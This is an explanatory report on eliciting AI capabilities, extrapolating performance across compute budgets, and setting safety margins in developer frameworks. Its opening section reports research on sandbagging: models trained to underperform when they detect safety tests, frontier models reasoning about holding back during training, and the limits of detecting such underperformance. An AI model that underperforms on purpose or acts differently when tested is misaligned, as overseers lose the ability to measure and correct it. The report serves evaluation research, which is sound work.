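*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) studied models that could resist reinforcement learning, which cannot reward an ability that a model never shows. The researchers taught versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform when they saw signs of a safety test and to work normally otherwise. On a set of programming tasks, one of these models passed about 65% of the checks in ordinary conditions and about 20% when it saw the sign of a test.

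Reinforcement learning restored the performance of the weakly trained versions but not the strongly trained ones. In one test, the model answered biology questions using a search tool. Although the training rewarded correct answers, the model's accuracy fell when it appeared to be in a safety test. Two years earlier, Greenblatt and colleagues had mostly succeeded with reinforcement learning, but their models imitated a weaker model rather than following a strategy of underperforming. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

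Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples restored the biology scores within 10 training steps and the programming scores within about 100. The programming examples came from a smaller model, and the researchers had kept only the good ones. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on weaker examples, performance did not reach the hidden level, so filtering out the mistakes may be what makes a weaker model's examples useful. If so, evaluators who have no expert solutions could use filtered examples instead.

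Other models could also detect the underperformance from the programming answers alone. However, Jang and colleagues expected the underperforming models to be easy to catch, because they reasoned openly about underperforming and had only narrow training in it. The researchers found that frontier models without this training could also reason about holding back when they had enough information about how they were being trained. These models were limited more by their tendency to act on such plans than by their ability to form them.

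Scores alone can occasionally expose sandbagging. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random should get about 25 right, and would get 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests. A score that low therefore suggests that the model knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use the same method to catch people who feign memory problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that the method failed on small language models, which responded to instructions to underperform by favouring certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. The method would also miss a model that imitated a weaker one, since its score would be at or above chance.

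*Propensities Please* (2026) points out a more basic difficulty with detection, which is that the evaluator may not know the model's true ability and so can't compare a score with it. Evaluators can make this comparison with the planted models only because someone knows the password.

Models' growing ability to recognise tests adds to the doubt. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability in current frontier models, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reasoned, unprompted, about being in an evaluation. A model that recognises a test could underperform or use what it knows about tests to cheat, so its score could be too low or too high. Recognising a test does not show that a model will do either, but it does mean that evaluators can't assume the model behaves the same way during a test as elsewhere.

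### A checklist for comparing methods

In July 2025, the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described a checklist that its researchers use across their work on cyber, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. It noted research showing that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The checklist asks researchers to:

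- set an appropriate baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study
- prevent test answers from leaking into development, and allow for differences between the development tasks and the test tasks
- find and fix glaring failures, and check that the model has suitable tools
- exhaust the prompting techniques that might help
- report the methods that failed as well as those that worked.

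In July 2026, NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, published further guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It warns that elicitation can overestimate a model's ability through overfitting, as well as underestimate it. The guidance also recommends that evaluators record every change to a test procedure, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. Readers can then see whether the reported method was the only one tried or the best of many.

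Evaluators should also record their predictions before the main experiment and report an uncertainty range with each result. The comparison needs held-out tasks and equal total budgets, as in tests of feedback loops.

To check the winning method, an evaluator can ask one team to hide a harmless but related skill in a copy of the model and a different team to look for it. The skill should resemble the dangerous task in length and format, for the reasons *The Elicitation Game* made clear. Even if a method finds ten hidden skills out of ten, it could still miss as many as 26% of similar skills (the 95% upper confidence limit), and abilities that nobody planted may be harder to find.

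## Estimating performance beyond the largest budget tested

Planted skills can show that an elicitation method works, but only at budgets the evaluator can afford. According to slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, safety evaluations typically cost less than $100, while a state actor could easily spend $10 million on inference, more than 100,000 times as much. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers also report getting far less time with models before release. The longest MirrorCode run took 19 days, so a team with two weeks could not have finished it.

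In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that developers should publish curves of performance against compute and revise their safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. If the realistic budget is larger than any tested, estimating performance requires extending the curve past its last measured point, and the estimate depends heavily on the formula used.

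### Extending the line

The simplest formula assumes that each tenfold increase in budget keeps adding the same number of percentage points. If a model scores *y*₀ at budget *B*₀ and its slope there is *g*, then

*y*(*B*) = *y*₀ + *g* · log₁₀(*B*/*B*₀).

The model in the invented cybersecurity example solved 38% of its tasks within 10 million tokens, and its slope was about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A billion tokens is two tenfold increases above 10 million, so the formula predicts 58%.

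An evaluator can also turn the formula round to find the budget at which the model would cross a danger threshold *T*:

*B* = *B*₀ · 10^((*T* − *y*₀)/*g*).

For a threshold of 50%, this gives 158 million tokens. METR discusses the same quantity in a July 2026 note on measuring agents by how their scores rise with spending. METR points out that it is finite only if the model can reach the target score at all, which the formula assumes.

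Straight lines of this kind have sometimes held over a wide range. METR quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early programming system, which solved close to 0% of problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. That is roughly 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in each half of the range. But no such line can continue past 100%, and many curves flatten long before that. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one agent solved over half of the InterCode exercises with 125,000 tokens, but progress slowed markedly after about 150,000, so extending the early slope would have badly overestimated the final score.

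A score with no upper limit, such as how many times faster a program runs, may follow a power law instead, so that each tenfold increase in budget multiplies the score by a constant. If the first tenfold increase raises a speed-up from 2 to 3, a power law predicts 4.5 after the next one and a straight line predicts 4. After two more tenfold increases, the predictions are about 10 and 6. An evaluator can't tell which formula is right from measurements that cover only a single tenfold increase.

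METR adds that an agent's curve can depend on the budget it expects to have. A curve measured with a limit of 10 million tokens may therefore underestimate how well the agent would perform if it were told from the start that it had a billion.

### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

The straight line describes an average over many tasks, and individual tasks behave quite differently. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies little, on a logarithmic scale, from run to run. The success rate on that task therefore stays low until the budget approaches that number, then climbs steeply and levels off. The paper approximates this S-shaped curve with a random walk, which models progress as many small, uncertain steps.

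Suppose a task requires 100 successful steps, each try at a step costs 10,000 tokens, and half the tries succeed. An average run needs 200 tries, or 2 million tokens, and about 95% of runs need between 1.7 and 2.3 million. An evaluator would see practically no successes with a limit of 1 million tokens and practically no failures with a limit of 3 million.

If the task instead requires only one lucky idea, and each 10,000-token try has a 1 in 200 chance of producing it, success still takes 2 million tokens on average, but 39% of runs succeed within 1 million. Ten runs of 1 million tokens then have the same chance of success as one run of 10 million, whereas on the 100-step task all ten short runs would fail. Jorgensen and colleagues found that agents' tasks look more like the 100-step case, and they conclude that evaluators will have to keep using longer runs.

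The average still rises smoothly if the tasks' token requirements are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale. In the invented example, a slope of 10 points means that the model can solve about 10 more of every 100 tasks with each tenfold increase in budget. The line continues to a billion tokens only if the set contains another 20 tasks that the model can solve with between 10 million and a billion tokens. Without such tasks, the curve will flatten even if the model could do much longer work. The longest task in AISI's narrow cybersecurity suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a plateau there could reflect the limits of the suite.

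Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising token use: models take on larger tasks, and they use more tokens on the same tasks. A benchmark's slope can reflect both, so an evaluator needs the per-task curves to tell them apart.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that token costs differ widely between runs of the same coding task, most of all on expensive tasks. Part of the apparent conflict with the finding of narrow variation may come from the difference between absolute and logarithmic scales. If every task's cost varies by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a $1 task ranges from $0.67 to $1.50 and a $10 task from $6.70 to $15. The dollar spread is ten times as large for the $10 task, but the logarithmic spread is the same. The study also found that using more tokens did not lead to higher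 success. This doesn't show that raising the token limit is useless, because an agent that is stuck tends to use a lot of tokens.

### What short runs can predict

An agent that hasn't finished a task after a million tokens needs more than a million, if it can do the task at all. A statistical model of the per-task curves can use this information, which a plain success rate ignores. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted such a model to 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens, which was enough to distinguish successive generations of AI models.

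Those 20 runs use at most 20 million tokens in total. The full evaluation makes five runs at each of 107 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, so it could use 26.75 billion, over 1,300 times as many. However, telling two generations apart is much easier than predicting what either will score at 50 million tokens. Evaluators could use short runs to decide which models need a full-length test, but shouldn't use them to conclude that a model stays below a threshold.

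Results from older models aren't enough to forecast a newer model's performance beyond the largest budget tested, because newer models also solve tasks that were out of reach before. On three of six benchmarks, including the capture-the-flag exercises, McFadyen and colleagues found that these gains were significantly larger on harder tasks, counting only tasks solved in at least two of five runs. The forecast would be easy if a new model differed from its predecessor only in needing a third of the tokens for every task. The curve would shift left by log₁₀ 3, or about 0.5, which adds about 5 points at a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

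An older model may have failed every attempt at such tasks, and its failures look the same whether a task was slightly or far too hard. Jorgensen and colleagues likewise found that newly solved tasks are hard to predict. Forecasts based on older models can also be too high. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Extrapolating repeated attempts

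For an attacker who can retry freely, the evaluator can extrapolate over the number of attempts. METR quotes *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, which found that the share of problems solved at least once often follows an "exponentiated power law" over four orders of magnitude. One way to write this for *k* attempts is

coverage(*k*) = *e*^(−*a* · *k*^(−*b*)),

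where *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted to the data. If a model solves 20% of problems with one attempt and 50% with 100, then *a* is 1.61 and *b* is 0.18. The formula predicts 74% for 10,000 attempts and 88% for a million. A straight line through the same two points gives 80% and then an impossible 110%.

Growth is this slow because the model's success rate varies between tasks. It will almost always solve a task with a 10% success rate within 50 attempts, but one with a 0.1% success rate may take 5,000. Growth around the ten-thousandth attempt therefore depends on how many tasks have success rates near 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who runs ten attempts at each task will learn almost nothing about how many such tasks there are.

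Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. They use the largest probabilities in a small test to forecast what will happen over orders of magnitude more queries. A query with a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing dangerous information would look safe in almost any pass-or-fail test, but this method treats it as a warning. They designed the method for a model answering huge numbers of requests, so it is better suited to forecasting the results of an attacker who tries thousands of differently worded questions than of one who gives an agent a single long task.

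These forecasts also depend on being able to tell which attempts succeeded. Bradley Brown and colleagues found that without an automatic verifier, common ways of choosing an answer, such as majority voting, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. An attacker in biology would probably lack such a verifier and so fall below the predicted curve early.

### Human working time and tokens

An evaluator may want to know how many tokens a test must allow before a failure is meaningful evidence that a model can't do the task. AISI's July 2026 study offers a way to estimate this from how long the task takes a skilled human. For 78 capture-the-flag exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. As a guide, AISI gives thousands of tokens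 for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour, and billions for a week.

Those examples indicate which way the exponent runs. If tokens grew as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, going from one hour to a 40-hour week would multiply them by at most 40, which can't turn millions into billions. The examples fit better if human time grows as tokens to that power, so that

tokens ∝ (human time)^*m*, with *m* between 1.0 and about 1.4.

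Suppose an hour-long task takes 1 million tokens. A 20-hour task would then take between 20 million and 72 million. The minimum of 30 million for The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network attack, falls within that range. A month of work (160 hours) would take between 160 million and 1.4 billion tokens. On the same assumption, a limit of 10 million tokens covers tasks of up to about 5 to 10 hours, and failures on much longer tasks are weak evidence about the model's ability.

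The law doesn't predict whether a model will succeed, and it probably underestimates how many tokens long tasks need. For each task, AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens, so a typical run needs more. Tasks that no agent solved have no token count, and if some of them failed because the token limit was too low, the data leave out the long tasks that need the most tokens. AISI also notes that the variation around the trend is large and that more efficient models could change the trend. The data cover only cybersecurity and software. In a laboratory, people spend much of their time waiting for results, which uses no tokens.

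### Whether training limits how far a model can go

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, James Tillman (2026), a researcher at Forethought, argues that the limits on extrapolation depend partly on how developers trained the model. Some models trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task gain from extra tokens only up to about that number. Tillman believes that the early reasoning models o1 and R1 were like this. Others keep improving at a million or a billion tokens, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*.

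Tillman thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. The timing fits AISI's finding that models released from November 2025 onwards made much better use of large budgets, but that finding alone doesn't show how much compute those models used per task in training.

To measure the effect, Tillman first defines the most compute per task that the model really learned from. Using the single largest training task would be misleading, because a model learns little from one exceptional case. Tillman instead chooses *N* so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than *N* each, and describes what happens beyond *N* with two numbers:

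- The *ceiling* is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. If gains end at 20 times *N*, the ceiling is 20.
- The *slope*, *p*, compares the gains beyond *N* with those that the earlier curve would predict. If *f* is the curve fitted to budgets up to *N*, the score at a larger budget *B* is *f*(*N*) + *p* · [*f*(*B*) − *f*(*N*)].

Suppose *N* is 1 million tokens, the model scores 28% with that budget, and the fitted curve predicts 48% at 100 million. If the model scores 38% at 100 million, it has made half of the predicted gain, so *p* is 0.5. A *p* of 1 would mean that the fitted curve had continued to hold, and a *p* of 0 would mean that the gains had stopped.

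In the invented example, an evaluator would want to know *N* because models with different values of *N* could have identical curves up to 10 million tokens. If *N* is 20 million tokens and the model can't extrapolate, its score will rise by only 3 more points, to 41%, and the forecast of 58% is far too high. If *N* is 1 million, the gains between 5 and 10 million tokens came at budgets larger than those used in training, which makes further gains more plausible. Outsiders rarely know how much compute each training task used, so evaluators should ask the developer.

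Tillman expects both numbers to improve as models manage long histories better and work in larger teams. Tillman also believes that in many cases the absolute ceiling either doesn't exist or lies between a thousand and a million times *N*. I'd treat that as a hypothesis, since few evaluators could afford to test it.

### Exchanging inference for training compute

Another approach is to estimate how much larger a model would have to be to match the gain from a bigger inference budget. For comparisons like this, Davidson and colleagues introduced the *compute-equivalent gain* in 2023, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Their estimates predate reasoning models and are mainly of historical interest, but the unit is still useful. On several benchmarks, for example, reasoning gave early reasoning models the same improvement as ten times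 the training compute would have.

In an August 2026 post published by MIRI, the research fellow Fernando Ruiloba Portilla estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. The post does not necessarily represent the institute's view.

The post's own figures suggest that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes less than 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. To score 70% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. If the models with less training are also smaller, they do less computation per token, so the difference in compute is smaller still. The estimate of 1.4 does agree with Ord's rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference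 has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, because 1/0.7 is 1.43. Villalobos and Atkinson had earlier estimated one to two orders of magnitude.

At the rate of 1.4, going from 10 million to a billion tokens should improve performance about as much as using 27 times the training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's range puts that multiplier between 10 and 100. A developer with two sizes of the same model could check the rate directly by finding how many tokens the smaller one needs to match the larger one on tasks related to the threat.

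A single exchange rate between training and inference compute would still be unreliable, because the rate depends on the task. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about nine times the compute of gpt-oss-20b. Per extra token, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one on the coding benchmark SciCode, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Once scores level off, more inference also no longer makes up for less training. The plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla found don't rule out Tillman's account, since they come from public benchmarks.

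A wealthy attacker can also hire people instead of buying more tokens. METR's note describes an *expenditure horizon*, the largest sum at which an agent does at least as well as humans given the same money. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents do better at low spending and humans do better at high spending. Extending the agent's curve to $10 million could therefore underestimate what an attacker could do by spending part of that money on experts.

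### A range for the invented example

The forecast of 58% needs a range, and chance alone makes that range wide. If the evaluator made five runs at each of 100 tasks, the rise from 35% to 38% over the last doubling is 15 more successful runs out of 500. A 95% interval for a count of 15 is about 8 to 25, so the true slope could be from 5.6 to 16.4 points per tenfold increase in budget. This treats the runs as independent, and the range would be wider if runs at the same task tend to succeed together.

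| Assumption beyond 10 million tokens | Score at 1 billion tokens | Budget needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gains stop at once | 38% | Never reached |
| Each tenfold adds half as much as the one before (5 points, then 2.5) | 45.5% | Never reached |
| Slope stays at 5.6 points | 49% | 1.4 billion |
| Slope stays at 10 points | 58% | 158 million |
| Slope stays at 16.4 points | 71% | 54 million |

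A reasonable report would give 58% as the straight-line forecast, with a range of 38% to 71%. Performance could still exceed 71% if the curve steepens or an attacker uses a better method.

The budget needed to reach 50% varies 26-fold between the lowest and highest constant slopes, but this may not affect the decision. At $1.20 per million tokens, close to the most that AISI's runs cost, the budget is between $65 and $1,700 per run, which even a poor attacker could pay. It matters more whether the curve keeps rising or flattens below 50%, and additional runs at 10 million tokens can't determine this.

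A few longer runs could indicate which assumption is right. The evaluator could resume 100 of the unfinished runs and let each continue to 100 million tokens. About 16 should succeed if the straight line holds, and about 8 if the gains halve. An evaluator who counts 12 or more successes as support for the straight line would pick the right assumption about nine times in ten. The extra tokens would cost at most $10,800.

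Measuring the slope over a wider span of budgets also helps. If the model solved 28% of the tasks within 1 million tokens, the slope from there to 10 million is again 10 points, but it is based on 50 successes instead of 15, which narrows the range for a constant slope to 53–64%. The evaluator can also test the formula by fitting it only to results below 1 million tokens and checking whether it predicts the score at 10 million.

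These methods are much less useful for estimating performance for the state actor with $10 million. Assuming a constant gain of 5.6 points per tenfold increase in budget gives a forecast of 66% after five such increases, while assuming 16.4 points gives 120%.

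## Setting the safety margin and deciding when to test again

A safety margin is the distance an evaluator requires between a measured result and a danger threshold, to cover what the test may have missed. In the invented cybersecurity example, the evaluator forecasts that the model would solve 58% of the tasks with a billion tokens per run. Suppose the danger threshold is 60%. The forecast is two points below it, but could easily be 13 points too low. The four common ways to set a margin lead to different decisions about this model.

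### Four kinds of margin

The simplest margin is an alarm score set below the danger threshold. If the threshold is 60%, for example, the developer might act once the model scores 50%. This needs no extra testing, and outsiders can easily check whether a score has reached the alarm. But how much protection the ten-point gap gives depends on how steeply performance rises with the token budget. If performance rises 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, the gap covers an attacker with ten times the tested budget. If it rises 18 points, as in AISI's hypothetical example, the gap covers an attacker with less than four times the tested budget. AISI also found that newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so an alarm score that suited last year's model may be too high for a newer one.

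A developer can instead test with a larger budget than the attacker could afford. This measures the effect of extra tokens directly, without a formula. METR (2026) points out that a score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off early, but becomes less useful if they keep rising at high spending. The plateaus that MIRI found support using this kind of margin, though the test budget has to grow with each generation of models. A bigger budget can't reveal the effect of a method that the evaluator never tries, such as weight updates.

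The third kind of margin is an allowance for future improvement. The evaluator estimates how much the score will rise before the next test as methods improve and prices fall, and adds that to the result. The estimate is mostly guesswork, and a sudden advance can exceed it. The allowance also works only if there will be a next test. If the score rises by one point a month, the allowance is 6 points for a model that the developer will retest in six months, but 36 points for published weights that people may still be using three years later.

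Finally, a developer can treat the threshold as crossed unless it can rule this out. Any doubt then counts in favour of caution, but only if the evaluator recognises it, so an overconfident evaluator will rule out too much. The rule is also too vague to apply until the developer specifies how low the probability of a crossing must be to count as ruled out.

### What happened to Anthropic's numbers

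Anthropic's policies have included at least three of these margins: a buffer below the threshold, an allowance for future improvement, and the rule for cases where it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that its original testing method specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. Anthropic replaced both with general requirements in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

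Both numbers look small in hindsight. If a developer tests again only after a fourfold increase in compute, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 for gains from better elicitation. AISI has reported that such gains can reach a factor of five to twenty. One percent of gpt-oss-120b's training cost would have been less than $95,000, but OpenAI's simulated attacker had a seven-figure budget.

Anthropic also had trouble meeting its own rules. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

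Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, relied on the third and fourth kinds of margin. Anthropic had to assess a model comprehensively if either of two things had happened since the last such assessment:

- The model had improved by "4x or more in Effective Compute". This unit expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it.
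- Six months' worth of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no metric for the effect of better methods.

The assessment then had to show that researchers could not get dangerously useful work out of the model, even with resources comparable to a real attacker's. Anthropic had to test versions without safety training, do at least basic fine-tuning, and informally forecast how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of testing. It also left a safety margin in case someone stole the model, or modified it through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products, in the months after testing, though it called these effects very difficult to estimate. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed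 the Capability Threshold".

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has neither trigger, and mentions the fourfold increase and the six months only in its changelog. It also no longer requires Anthropic to show that researchers can't elicit dangerous results, or specifies how much effort evaluators must put into elicitation. Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models "every 3-6 months". It must also publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

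The reports are at least as frequent as the old six-month trigger, and they cover models already on sale. But if someone finds a much better way to elicit a public model's capabilities, that alone doesn't require an update before the next report. The new policy is more specific about money than the old one. Its threshold for novel weapons gives "a program with millions of dollars available" as an example of the attacker. A model can reach the threshold for automated AI research by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a cost within a factor of five of what they cost.

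### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the laws

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and plans to combine automated tests that take few resources with less frequent "Deep Dives". OpenAI also listed sandbagging and long-range autonomy among its research categories, for which it was still developing threat models and elicitation techniques. Large budgets are likely to matter most for long-range autonomy.

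OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after a few days of testing, the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore assumed the worst and tightened security, extended monitoring to all of Astra's agentic uses, including training and evaluation, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the stricter controls by more than three weeks.

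By then, OpenAI was already preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (19 August 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said that a framework to codify this was in progress.

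Google DeepMind makes a looser commitment about later changes. Its safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The company therefore decides both when an update is necessary and whether to make one.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe these company frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In Europe, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. They must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and submit quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

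California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This could discourage precise promises. A developer that commits to testing at a billion tokens could be fined if it stops at ten million, a risk it could largely avoid by committing only to "appropriate" elicitation. Companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have begun writing separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

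### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

SaferAI, a nonprofit, graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria in December 2025. Three of the criteria bear directly on safety margins.

| Criterion | Highest scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for post-training improvements | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
| Stating how often to evaluate | Anthropic, 100%; Naver, 90% | Seven companies at 10% or below |
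| Justifying that elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI, 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft, 75% | Five companies at 0% |

Microsoft scored 50% for promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months to check for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Naver tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying both a time interval and an increase in compute as triggers for testing. It has since removed both triggers, so the score in the table is too high for its current policy.

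For these scores, SaferAI checked whether each company's written framework contained a commitment, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its framework suggests. Even so, the scores were lowest on the subject of this comparison. Most of the twelve companies wrote little or nothing in their frameworks about how fine-tuning, scaffolds or other later improvements could raise a model's capabilities.

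### Brown's proposal to write in a budget

Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, argues that the frameworks omit a more basic number, which is how much to spend on running the model during a test. In a June 2026 interview for No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said that companies developed many of these policies around the time of ChatGPT, when GPT-3 could do scarcely more with $10 million than with $10. Evaluators now have to choose a budget because current models can do much more with $10,000 than with $10. "The policies that exist today don't really address that question," Brown said, though he acknowledged that some do better than others.

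Brown wants the frameworks to account for high-compute use. In the interview, he suggested either setting an explicit budget or plotting performance against compute. If testing at the full budget is too expensive, he thought developers could measure the slope up to a certain point and extrapolate, though he said there had been little research on this. He declined to take a position on whether developers should release models that become dangerous only at very large budgets.

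In the invented example, $10 buys about 8 million tokens at $1.20 per million, and the model would score about 37%. On the straight-line forecast, spending $10,000 would raise the score to about 67%. If a framework doesn't specify the budget, the developer can choose one that puts the model above or below the 60% threshold.

However, a fixed token budget would become too low as prices fell and attackers could afford more tokens, unless someone kept raising it. It also wouldn't account for differences in method, which can give two teams with the same budget very different scores. It seems better to name the attacker and the amount of money that attacker could spend on one target, then require the developer to report the whole curve of scores against spending up to that amount. If the developer can't afford to test that far, it should publish a forecast of the remaining scores with an uncertainty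 range.

Some tests will remain impractical however much a developer spends. The only definitive way to test a system on very long tasks may be to run it for a long time, according to *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on a lecture Brown gave at Stanford. Developers that release new models every few weeks can't run each one for a year before release.

### Combining the gains in the invented example

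The forecast of 58% is for a plain agent, one with a fixed prompt and fixed weights. Suppose the evaluator also measured gains of 6 percentage points from feedback loops and 5 from weight updates, each against a plain agent with the same total budget. Both measurements used 10 million tokens per run, a budget at which the plain agent scored 38%. Adding both gains to the forecast would give 69%, but that sum may not be reliable.

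Adding these gains together may count the same tasks more than once. If each point represents one of the 100 tasks, raising the budget to a billion tokens adds 20 solved tasks to the original 38. The six tasks gained from feedback may be among those 20, because a model that would have given up can reach the answer either with a hint or with more time. The five gained from weight updates may also be among the 20 or the six.

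- If the extra tokens alone would solve all the tasks gained from feedback and weight updates, the score at a billion tokens stays at 58%.
- If feedback adds six new tasks and weight updates only solve tasks that feedback also solves, the score is 64%.
- If there is no overlap at all, the score is 69%.

The model reaches the threshold if at least two of the eleven points are new. The range of 58% to 69% assumes that the 58% forecast is exact, but the forecast has its own range of 38% to 71%. The result could also exceed 69%, because one method can make another more effective. In TTT-Discover's kernel experiment, for example, weight updates made a real difference only when attempts could build on earlier solutions.

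The evaluator can narrow the range by recording which tasks each method solves. Suppose an agent with both feedback and weight updates solves eight more tasks than the plain agent at 10 million tokens. If the plain agent solves three of those eight when run to 100 million tokens, only five could still be new at a billion tokens, and the range shrinks to 58–63%.

Without that extra test, the margin rules give these decisions:

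| Rule | Figure compared | Act as if the threshold were crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | Forecast of 58% against 60% | No |
| Alarm at 50%, applied to scores at 10 million tokens | 38%, or 49% if both gains add up | No |
| Alarm at 50%, applied to the forecast | 58% | Yes |
| Test the plain agent at a billion tokens | About 58%, give or take 4 points | Too close to call |
| Allow for six months of falling prices | 61% | Yes |
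| Act unless the evaluator can rule it out | 58–69% | Yes |

An alarm set ten points below the threshold would miss this model if the evaluator applied it to scores at the tested budget. The model scored 38% at that budget, so the alarm would have to be at least 22 points below the threshold to catch it. Resuming the 310 unfinished runs to test at a billion tokens would cost up to about $370,000 and would probably not settle whether the model reaches the threshold. With 500 runs in total, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 4 points, even if the runs are independent.

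The allowance for falling prices assumes that the attacker can spend $1,200 per run, which buys a billion tokens at $1.20 per million. If prices fell fourfold a year, the same budget would buy 2 billion tokens after six months, adding 3 points on the straight line. At that rate, the forecast would reach 60% after about four months. The fourfold rate is only an illustration here, because Ord's figure was for the cost of training.

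The reasonable decision is to treat the threshold as crossed and put the corresponding safeguards in place before release. The evaluator should report that the capability couldn't be ruled out, since no test has shown the model reaching the 60% threshold. The decision is the same for a closed model's ordinary customers, who usually can't update its weights, because the range without weight updates is 58–64%, which still includes the threshold.

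### Whether wide margins flag every model

Developers have a serious objection to this kind of reasoning. If they must allow for 11 points of added gains and 13 points of forecast error, they can clear a model only if its forecast is below 36%. The invented model already scores higher than that with 10 million tokens. Nearly every strong model would fail such a rule, so useful releases would be delayed and the public would learn little about which models are the most dangerous.

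Burdensome rules can also distort the measurements. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. A wide margin strengthens this incentive by imposing those burdens on models that may be harmless. Anthropic cited the incentive as one reason for rewriting the policy. Its critics could reply that weaker commitments reduce the pressure on evaluators only by also reducing the protection.

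How wide the margin should be depends on the relative costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *M* the cost of missing this, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Acting has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever *p* exceeds about 5%. If the two are equally harmful, it should wait until *p* exceeds 50%. A miss that contributed to a mass-casualty attack would do far more harm than a few months' delay, so even a small probability can justify acting. But the developer still has to estimate *p* for each model, because acting on every imaginable doubt amounts to setting *p* to 1 for all of them.

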